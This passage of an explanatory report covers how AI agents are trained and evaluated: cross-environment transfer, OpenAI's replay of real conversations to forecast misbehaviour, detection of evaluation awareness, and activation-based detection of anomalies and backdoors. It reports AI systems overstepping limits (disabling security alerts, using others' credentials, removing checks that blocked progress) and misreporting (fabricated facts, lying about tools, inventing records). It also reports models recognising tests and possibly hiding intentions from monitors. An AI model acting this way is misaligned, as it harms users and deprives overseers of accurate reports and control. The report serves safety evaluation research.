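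Within one environment, skill carried over well from easy tasks to hard ones. Training the 7B model only on easy WebShop tasks raised its score on the hard ones from 17.4% to 77.5%, close to the 81.4% it reached by training on hard tasks. On SearchQA, training on easy questions raised the score on hard ones only from 10.4% to 21.1%. Starting with easy tasks and moving on to hard ones often worked better than mixing them.

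Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The table gives the changes for the 7B model, in percentage points.

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best result elsewhere | Worst result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +58 | +5 | BabyAI, +12 | AlfWorld, −2 |
| SearchQA | +15 | +6 | WebShop, +18 | AlfWorld, −10 |
| TextCraft | +47 | +7 | BabyAI, +11 | SearchQA, +1 |
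| AlfWorld | +65 | +3 | BabyAI, +6 | SearchQA, −2 |
| BabyAI | +22 | −3 | TextCraft, +6 | WebShop, −18 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points in the others. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since each environment had only 90 to 400 test tasks. Even so, a developer who tests an agent only on new tasks from its training environments could badly overestimate how well it will do elsewhere.

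Xi and colleagues attribute the largest gain to a skill that SearchQA and WebShop share. Before training, the model pasted the shopper's entire request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it picked out the key details and searched for those. They attribute the largest drop to the agent learning to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because the same BabyAI training raised the 3B model's WebShop score from 15% to 28%.

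Transfer also depends on the target environment. Training in any of the other environments helped the 7B model in TextCraft and BabyAI, but transfer to AlfWorld was difficult. AlfWorld returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, which gives an unprepared agent little to learn from.

The researchers then trained agents from one environment in a second one, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The agents usually learned the new environment about as well as a fresh model and forgot little of the old one. For example, an agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5% in TextCraft, compared with 80.9% for one trained only in TextCraft, and its WebShop score barely changed.

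Adding the second environment improved scores much less in the three environments that remained unseen. Averaged over all 20 pairs, the published scores in those three are 3.8 points above the untrained model's, compared with 3.4 points after training in one environment. The order of the two environments could matter more than adding the second. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 15.6 points higher in TextCraft than agents that trained in the reverse order.

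Xi and colleagues also trained agents on all five environments, either in sequence or mixed together, and the two methods produced comparable results. This is useful for a developer who wants to add environments one at a time without retraining from scratch. But because all five were used in training, no unseen environment was left to test whether the mixture generalises better.

### Count, variety or similarity

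Training in one environment can also make an agent worse in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters separately in WebShop, AlfWorld, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory. The starting model had already learned from example transcripts, mostly from these environments. Training in any one of the four lowered its score in each of the other three. For example, its WebShop score fell from 38.3% to 30.5% after training in AlfWorld, whereas the score of Xi and colleagues' 7B model rose by 6 points for the same pair. The two models and their earlier training differ, so the environments alone don't determine how much transfers.

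Similarity between environments was an unreliable guide. AlfWorld and SciWorld both involve moving and using objects in rooms, yet training in Sokoban, an abstract grid puzzle, left the SciWorld score higher (13.0%) than training in AlfWorld did (10.0%). Liu and colleagues suggest that an environment preserves other skills better if it gives the agent more information to sift through and requires longer plans. They measured these by the average length of the descriptions the agent reads and the average number of steps it takes. Many other explanations would fit a ranking of only four environments equally well, and Liu and colleagues call this evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

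They tested the first part of the idea more directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. A household scene might include a monitor showing a shopping page. With these details, the model trained in WebShop scored 25.8% on AlfWorld, compared with 17.0% without them and 21.9% before any WebShop training. Its scores in Sokoban and SciWorld rose by less. The model trained in AlfWorld benefited only slightly. Adding irrelevant details takes little effort, and it resembles how Kutasov and colleagues added unused tool descriptions to Claude's safety training.

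None of these studies completely separates the effects of count, variety and similarity. The game experiments show that count matters when the new situations follow the same rules. Variety probably helps more when the rules differ, because unlimited multiplication problems did not replace other kinds of puzzle. Similarity helps when two environments require the same skill, as SearchQA and WebShop do, but a shared setting is not enough. A cleaner experiment would train one model on 16 closely related environments and another on 16 very different ones, then test both on environments that range from similar to their training to very different from it.

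Until someone runs that experiment, the email assistant's developer would do better to consider what the firm's work requires than to aim for a particular number of environments. The assistant will need to search a messy inbox, keep track of a long job and recover from unhelpful error messages. Training environments that require these skills are promising even if they don't involve customer records. Environments that list the valid actions at every step could teach the assistant a habit that won't work at the firm.

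### Why greater competence need not improve conduct

All these scores measure whether the agent completed its task. Training in 256 environments that check only the finished database could make the email assistant much better at migrations without rewarding it for keeping the backups.

CoinRun has the same ambiguity as the mazes with the cheese in the corner. The coin is always at the far right, so a score of 97.8% on new levels doesn't show whether the agent heads for the coin or just runs right. Even unlimited levels would not resolve this unless some had the coin elsewhere, and minimax regret training selects for levels of that kind.

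Scoring only the result can encourage bad conduct. In SearchQA, the agent gets a reward only if its answer exactly matches the reference. A wrong guess therefore scores the same as admitting ignorance, and a lucky guess gets the full reward. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify the trained agents' errors. Guessing or fabrication accounted for 23.8% of the SearchQA errors by agents trained in that environment and 21.2% of those by agents trained in other environments. These are shares of errors, so they don't show whether training made fabrication more common, but nothing in the reward discouraged it. Greater skill with tools could also make an agent's misconduct more damaging.

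Training in more varied environments may also improve conduct if those environments reward good conduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that rewarding good traits in health conversations improved behaviour on unrelated tests, so a wider range of such environments might improve it further. The studies of competence didn't measure this. A direct test would repeat the experiment with 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and score conduct in 50 held-out ones. Building the environments would be the hard part. Zeng and colleagues made all 400 of theirs by hand after struggling to get unambiguous questions and reliable checkers from language models, even for puzzles with exact answers.

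## Observation: replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

A developer whose product is already in use can test a new model on real conversations instead of writing every test by hand. Its users have supplied millions of situations, with vague requests, typing errors and changes of subject as often as they really occur. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI have an unreleased model continue these conversations, a method they call Deployment Simulation.

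OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model. Suppose one is from a user who has been planning a holiday for four messages and now asks what the trip will cost per person. OpenAI keeps the conversation up to and including that question (the prefix) and deletes the current model's reply and everything after it. The unreleased model then answers the question under conditions as close as possible to those in the real product.

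An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list of categories. For each category, they write a grader, which is a prompt that tells another language model how to recognise that misbehaviour. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast for the released model. If OpenAI releases the model, it runs the same graders on real replies and compares the two rates. The researchers freeze the graders before making the forecast because a later change to one could alter the share it flags even if the model behaved exactly as forecast.

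The replay stops after one reply, so it leaves out any different question the holidaymaker would have asked after reading the new model's answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### Four models and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They came from four successive models that reason before they answer, with about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 from GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast each later model's behaviour from conversations with its predecessor.

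They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend emotionally on the assistant. The other nine concern misaligned conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 did the grading, and for misaligned conduct it also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before its reply.

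The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These final forecasts came after the release, so OpenAI could not have used them to decide whether to release the model. The team later corrected two mistakes in the comparison figures. It is mildly reassuring that both corrections made the team's own method look worse.

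Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with two alternatives. The first used Challenging Prompts, a selection of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, which OpenAI already uses to test its models. These prompts exist for nine of the harmful-reply categories. The researchers converted scores on these prompts into expected rates by fitting a line, on logarithmic scales, to the scores and real rates of the three earlier models. The second alternative assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common in the new model as in the last one.

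### Large changes and small ones

In the nine categories with Challenging Prompts, real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 on 13 occasions across the three releases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the Challenging Prompts 7. The simulation's one miss was disallowed sexual content, which it predicted would fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but which rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies. The Challenging Prompts also missed this rise.

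The gap of 12 to 7 somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test gave no direction, which the researchers counted as wrong. The simulation got all three right, but on very little evidence. Its extremism rates were between 0.7 and 1.9 per 100,000, which would be one to three flagged replies in samples of about 200,000. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the Challenging Prompts got 7 of 10.

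When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method did much better than guessing. The simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases and the Challenging Prompts in 9.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
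| Violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In calculator hacking, a fault that first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser to do a calculation but behaves as though it had searched for information. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low, the largest error in the study. A developer relying on it would have expected the problem to almost disappear, but it more than tripled.

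Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases would typically mean about 7 or 15 actual cases. Across the three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others and remain so from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption of no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both.

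For the formal comparison, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. Common kinds of misbehaviour have the most influence on this average. The simulation's success with lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure with fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

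It did better against the Challenging Prompts, scoring lower in six of nine categories. The difference in the average would ordinarily count as statistically significant (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't treat it as confirmation because they corrected the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and in 8 of these the simulation was closer to the real rate than an assumption of no change. OpenAI emphasises this result because large changes matter most to a decision about release. But choosing categories by how much their real rates changed favours the simulation, since the assumption of no change is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one. Before release, a developer can see only which forecasts differ from current rates. Eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor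 of at least 1.5. The real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of those categories and in the opposite direction in the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking).

It is safer to compare the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, as the researchers did when they forecast the direction of change, because a bias that affects both simulations equally cancels out. For harassment, the forecast of 36.5 is only slightly below GPT-5.2's simulated rate of 37.6, although it looked like a large improvement over GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.

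### Changed traffic and unfaithful simulation

A forecast for GPT-5.4 can go wrong because people talk to GPT-5.4 about different things than they discussed with GPT-5.2. It can also go wrong because the simulated conditions differ from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued prefixes from its own real conversations. The error then splits into two factors:

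forecast / real rate = (A / B) × (B / real rate),

where A is GPT-5.4's simulated rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, which is the forecast, and B is its simulated rate on its own. A and B come from the same simulation, so they differ only because the conversations differ. B and the real rate involve the same model and the same traffic, so any difference beyond chance comes from the simulation. The factors can also cancel. If the change in traffic doubled a forecast and poor simulation halved it, the forecast would look perfect.

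The largest errors came mainly from the simulation. If the simulated conditions had matched the product exactly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the mismatch therefore accounted for at least an eightfold error. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a technical difference in how they generated replies, which they say they have since fixed. If so, later forecasts should be better, but the GPT-5.4 results can't confirm this.

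The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging for routine updates. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related models in the same product, and people had little reason to use the second very differently. The effect might be large for a model that suddenly gained access to users' email, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such a change.

Traffic also changes while a model is in use. In the typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

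### Whether the model takes a replay for a test

Real conversations contain few of the signs that mark a constructed test. Williams and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-5.2 on real conversations, simulated ones and conventional evaluations. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judged whether it came from ordinary use or a test. Another monitor checked the chain of thought for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario, such as how someone will grade the answer.

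| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Contained metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for cheating to earn reward | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench (software repairs) | 100% | 29% |
| MonorepoBench (agentic coding) | 99.5% | 17% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 1.5% |
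| OpenAI-Proof QA (difficult questions) | 98.9% | 0.8% |

The judging model relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved school assignments and users trying out the model's abilities. Almost every mathematics transcript was recognisable as a test, yet the model seldom reasoned about oversight in them.

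A third measure was the share of transcripts in which the model stated in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment. The share was 0.018% for real conversations, 0.007% for simulated ones and 26.8% for the scheming tests. The last figure is a poor guide to scheming tests in general, because nearly all the transcripts counted came from one scenario about sabotaging a safety evaluation. That scenario supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming-test transcripts and had a rate of 44%. The rate was below 3% in most of the other scenarios.

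The close match between real and simulated conversations is partly due to the experiment's design. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, and in both groups everything before the last reply was real. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies. A capable model might notice that those replies don't sound like its own, and this experiment doesn't test whether it would. A judgement about the transcript also doesn't show what the model represents internally, which researchers study with probes.

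### Agents and their simulated tools

Replaying a chat is easier than replaying the email assistant's week at the firm. If the new model runs a command that the old one didn't, the recording contains no result for it. Giving the new model the real inbox and shell would defeat the purpose of the test, which is to find out whether it would delete the customer records before it has the chance to do so.

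Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, running on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 took over from a point in each session, and GPT-5.4 generated the tools' responses. To make these realistic, the researchers let the simulator consult the original session, so that a command repeated from that session got the same response, including any error message. The simulator could also run harmless commands on a copy of the code as it had stood at the time, consult a database of past tool calls and their results, and read from network services without changing anything.

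To check the simulation's realism, the researchers showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. The researchers had alternated between improving the simulator's prompt and the judge's over eight rounds, so the judge was not especially easy to fool.

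It was still the same model as the simulator, and a newer model might notice things that it missed. The sessions also came only from work where OpenAI had the complete state of the code. An inbox is harder to reconstruct, because other people write to it and respond to what the assistant sends. The original session becomes less helpful as the new model departs from it, and a model that misbehaves in a new way has probably departed far from it.

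When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at roughly the same rates as in the real ones. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's later conduct, so the coding experiment shows that the simulated tools are realistic but not that the forecasts are accurate.

### WildChat as a public substitute

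Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's conversation logs, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset, instead. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in the new replies with those in real use.

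Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. That is better than might be expected, given that the WildChat conversations were two years old and involved far less capable models. When two models were compared, the WildChat results correctly indicated 64% of the time which one would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider can therefore learn roughly how common a problem is, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is better than the last.

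Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. When the graders couldn't see it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1. The increase was not statistically significant, but some kinds of misconduct are defined by what appears in the reasoning. For example, OpenAI counts a reply as fabricating facts if the model presents something as true after indicating in its reasoning that it isn't.

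WildChat might also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, because its conversations took place on ChatGPT. It contains only chat, so it can't help predict how an agent with access to email will behave. Comparable public records of agents' work would be far more revealing but far harder to publish, because they would contain companies' files and correspondence.

A company can also let outsiders work inside it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. Each can use some of the resources available to OpenAI's own researchers, such as unreleased models, evaluation data and monitoring systems, as its assessment requires. One assessor, Apollo Research, will examine, among other things, whether models have tried to undermine safeguards during internal use. The blogger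 welcomes the agreements but notes that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

### Whether coverage becomes a matter of sample size and auditing

Williams and colleagues argue that developers who replay real traffic don't have to think of the situations in advance. In their view, coverage then depends largely on simulating enough conversations and on having an audit sensitive enough to find the misbehaviour in them.

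The argument is sound for ordinary chat, because a random sample includes situations that no test designer would have invented, in the proportions in which they occur. For example, few people would have written a test for calculator hacking, in which a model pretends to search the web while doing arithmetic. Williams and colleagues say their audit of a simulated deployment would have found it before GPT-5.1's release.

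The sample size needed to detect a fault can be calculated from how often the fault occurs. The researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned conduct would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and they found no new kind in the roughly 700,000 conversations they examined after the release. In that many conversations, a fault at that rate would be expected about 20 times, with only a 1 in 200 chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The same calculation for 200,000 simulated conversations gives a detection limit of about 0.01% of replies, or one in 10,000.

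The calculation assumes that the audit never misses a fault that occurs ten times or more. The evidence for this is a test of whether the audit would find one fault, calculator hacking, which was fairly common and which the researchers already knew about. They acknowledge that this evidence is limited.

A large audit can miss something serious if it leaves out relevant transcripts, as happened when Anthropic searched for security incidents. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. But the AI agent it had used to find the relevant transcripts had missed some, and when Anthropic scanned those too, it found a fourth case.

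The graders have a similar weakness. OpenAI uses the same graders before and after release, so if one of them misses half of all fabricated facts, it will do so in both the forecast and the real replies. The two rates will agree even though each is half what it should be. Several of the graders also depend on a chain of thought that openly shows what the model is doing, and Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions.

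Even a perfect audit can only find behaviour that appears in its sample. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and detecting rare disasters takes far larger samples. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results would help detect some of them, as Williams and colleagues suggest, if someone knows which conversations are risky.

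Replaying more recorded conversations doesn't help test a new affordance. The email assistant's developer could replay every chat it has recorded, and the assistant would never have access to an inbox, because users had no way to provide one in those chats. The developer could add the new tools to old conversations, but a person who asks a chatbot how to move a database writes something quite different from an employee who wants an agent to move it by Friday.

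The sample also leaves out much of the traffic. For the main study, OpenAI used only ChatGPT conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, programs that reach its models through the API (the interface for software developers), Codex sessions, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions protect privacy or reflect technical limits, but they remove most of the settings that resemble the firm's. A firm that connects a model to its own email system would normally do so through the API. The study's rates apply to individuals chatting without attachments, and a larger sample of those chats would not make the rates apply to the firm.

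A replay in which the new model writes only one reply per conversation can't show failures that build up over a week from its own mistakes, because the previous model wrote the earlier replies.

### Building tests from real work

A developer can also build new tests from real transcripts. For example, it might take a transcript of an ordinary database migration and add a full disk, a deadline and a single remaining backup, which the model might be tempted to delete. Everything else, including the file names, colleagues and interruptions, would be authentic. Such a test doesn't measure how often the temptation arises, but it lets the developer try a rare situation without the overly neat details that make most constructed tests recognizable.

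Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes test scenarios that start from real internal transcripts and run on realistic infrastructure, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. But Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect. It therefore wants part of its case for safety to rest on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use.

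Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessment of alignment. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi replies that it could undermine the assessment considerably, and much more so if a model is dangerously misaligned. The logic of this reply is persuasive, because such a model has the strongest reason to behave well when it suspects a test. A low average rate of evaluation awareness across ordinary models would therefore not settle how far to trust tests of a dangerously misaligned one.

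Test recognition can also make a model look worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes a study of models that often engage in metagaming. They respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests overstated how badly they would behave. The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test partly explained the difference. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which suggests that developers can sometimes use a test to rank models even when it gives the wrong rate of bad behavior.

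### Fixed tests, observation and adversarial audits

The same article describes how OpenAI combines three kinds of evidence. The first is a fixed set of tests for known faults, such as getting around restrictions, misleading users or exposing sensitive data. Because every model gets the same tasks, developers can see whether a fault has returned. But the tests cover only faults already identified, and a scenario that seemed realistic to one generation of models may seem obviously artificial to the next.

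Observing models in training and in use can reveal failures that nobody would have thought to test for. In one case, a user told an OpenAI agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include the security alerts posted there and disabled them. A developer who knows about this misunderstanding could easily write a test for it.

Observing real use also has limits. Users and tasks change, so a fall in incidents may only mean that people have started asking for easier things. Safeguards that block a harmful action also prevent researchers from seeing what the agent would have done next. Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own staff, whose work differs from that of most customers. Replaying the same conversations with several models makes comparisons between them fairer, but OpenAI now acknowledges that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can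 reveal that a replay is artificial, even when the task came from real use.

OpenAI uses AI agents as adversarial auditors to look for failures that are too rare or too harmful to wait for. An auditor changes the task or the surroundings, observes what the model does, and uses the result to choose its next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and replacing lost records with invented ones without telling the user. Researchers then turn confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models.

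The number of failures an auditor finds depends on how long and how cleverly it searches, so the count can't serve as a failure rate. Anthropic suggests judging each finding by whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in a real deployment, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. If, after 10,000 attempts, an auditor gets the email assistant to delete the only backup, the developer still has to find out whether the situation was impossibly contrived or something ordinary, such as a full disk. Searching recorded migrations for full disks would help answer that. The developer could then rebuild the case from a real transcript to see whether the assistant still deletes the backup.

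## Internal evidence: how far new activations lie from familiar ones

Replays and audits reveal a failure only if a person or grader recognises it. A developer can also look for unfamiliar situations without judging behaviour, by comparing the model's activations on a new input with those from testing. The developer first runs the model on trusted inputs, such as chats in which it behaved well, and summarises the activations, usually by their average and how much they vary. The developer then measures how far the activations on each new input are from this summary, and flags the input if the distance exceeds a threshold.

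For the email assistant, the trusted inputs would be its chat tests. Flagged inputs might include an unusual database error or an inbox in Portuguese. The method is attractive because nobody has to predict what a failure will look like. But distance only measures how unfamiliar an input is, and the developer needs to know how well unfamiliarity predicts failure.

### Measuring the distance

The activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, or vector, h. Some of these numbers vary much more than others on ordinary inputs, so a large change in one may mean less than a small change in another. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

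√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the mean of the trusted activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which ones vary together.

Suppose there are just two numbers, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.25. The formula becomes √(x²/4 + y²/0.25). The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance, but (2, 0) scores 1 and (0, 2) scores 4. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so a value of 2 is unremarkable for the first number but very unusual for the second.

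The covariance matrix can also reveal unusual combinations. If both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, they nearly always rise and fall together. The point (1, 1) then scores about 1.0 and (1, −1) about 4.5, although neither coordinate is unusual on its own. A simpler "diagonal" version ignores correlations and gives both points a score of about 1.4. This version needs far less data because it estimates only the variances. A layer with 4,096 numbers has 4,096 variances, but its full covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

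Distance from a single mean can mislead if the trusted inputs fall into separate groups. Suppose chats about cooking lie near −5 on some scale and chats about code near 5. The mean is 0, so a new input at 0 looks typical even though no trusted input was near it. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this by measuring how far the new input is from the closest trusted one, which here is about 5 units. A related score, the local outlier factor, compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are.

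### Choosing the layer, the token and the threshold

A language model computes activations at every layer for every token, and researchers disagree about which ones to use. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses the last hidden layer of a separate monitoring model. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) averages the second-to-last layer's activations over all tokens. It computes one mean for safe inputs and another for unsafe ones, then measures a new input's distance to the nearer mean, so a familiar kind of attack doesn't count as unfamiliar.

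*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instead takes the activations of the prompt's last token at every layer and scores how much they change from one layer to the next. The method is meant to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. It monitors every layer because the clearest signs of a backdoor appear in the middle layers of Llama-3, the middle to late layers of Qwen and the late layers of Gemma-2. A developer who monitored only the layer that worked best in one model could therefore miss those signs in another.

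The activation at the last token of a prompt can reflect everything before it, while an average over a long input may dilute a brief anomaly. But a score taken at the end of the prompt doesn't cover anything the model does afterward, so for a week-long migration, the developer would have to score the assistant's activations again at each step.

The threshold has to come from trusted data, because in thousands of dimensions even ordinary inputs are far from the mean. A typical set of 4,096 independent, normally distributed numbers is √4096 = 64 standard deviations from the mean. Feng and colleagues set the threshold so that only 1% of ordinary safe conversations exceed it. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* uses leave-one-out calibration, which compares each trusted example with a summary of all the others, so that no example looks closer to the summary because it was included in it. Neither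 method controls the rate of false alarms on harmless inputs that differ from the trusted ones.

### Neuron coverage and surprise adequacy

Software engineers tried to use activations to choose tests well before they applied these distances to chatbots. In 2017, researchers proposed neuron coverage for systems such as those that steer self-driving cars. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates above a set level. It adapts code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run.

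A few tests can achieve high neuron coverage while including very few of the possible combinations of active neurons. Suppose each of 1,000 neurons is active on a random half of inputs, independently of the others. Each neuron has a 1 in 1,024 chance of staying inactive through ten tests, so ten tests leave only about one neuron uncovered. Yet they include at most ten of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. Later work defined stricter versions of neuron coverage, but in experiments published in 2020, raising neuron coverage tended to produce less natural test inputs and reveal fewer faults.

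Surprise adequacy, introduced in 2019, is closer to today's methods. It measures how much a test input's activations differ from those of the training data. In one version for classifiers, the score is a/b, where a is the distance between the input's activations and those of the nearest training example of the predicted class, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of any other class. If a is 3 and b is 6, the score is 0.5. If b is 1.5 instead, the score is 2, because the input is far from its predicted class relative to the gap between classes. Testers would then choose inputs that cover a range of scores from familiar to very surprising.

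In later comparisons on image classifiers, simple measures of the classifier's uncertainty were better than surprise adequacy at identifying the inputs it would get wrong. This version of the score also needs a fixed set of classes, which open-ended conversation doesn't have. Developers therefore have good reason to compare any activation distance with simpler signals and to check that it identifies real failures.

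### Language models with a planted faulty rule

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside a model without first explaining how the model works. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B that they had trained to answer in two ways. If a prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, the model was supposed to answer correctly. If it contained a name from another group, which included Bob, the model was supposed to follow a faulty rule. (These characters are unrelated to the Alice and Bob policies of Barzdukas and colleagues.)

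The original version of this test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging any input without "Alice". Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names. They built the detectors from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. Every test input was therefore new in some way, and the detector had to pick out the ones with Bob-like names. With the extra names, detection became harder or stayed about the same in every task but one.

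The researchers scored activations with Mahalanobis distance, the local outlier factor and several other methods. They also tried a probe for common misconceptions, a test of how easily rephrasing changed the answer, and attribution, which estimates how much changing each part of the network would affect the answer. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor did slightly better, at 0.846 and 0.762. On Mistral, the misconception probe scored only 0.642, and the rephrasing test was no better than guessing.

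Averages over the different detectors show how much depended on the task.

| Task | AUROC, Mistral | AUROC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | faulty rule not learned |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | faulty rule not learned |

Llama did learn the faulty rules for population and sentiment, so the low scores on those tasks mean that detection failed. The science questions had an additional problem because the correct answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. This may have made every test input look anomalous, whichever name it contained.

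Better distance formulas may not help much. Scores for Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97, so the two methods mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks and layers. Attribution gave a more independent signal, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations didn't improve detection.

The results also show that detecting unusual processing differs from detecting errors. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.790). In modular addition, where Mistral had barely learned to behave differently for the two groups, the detectors still averaged 0.88, so they could evidently separate the names even when the difference hardly affected the answers.

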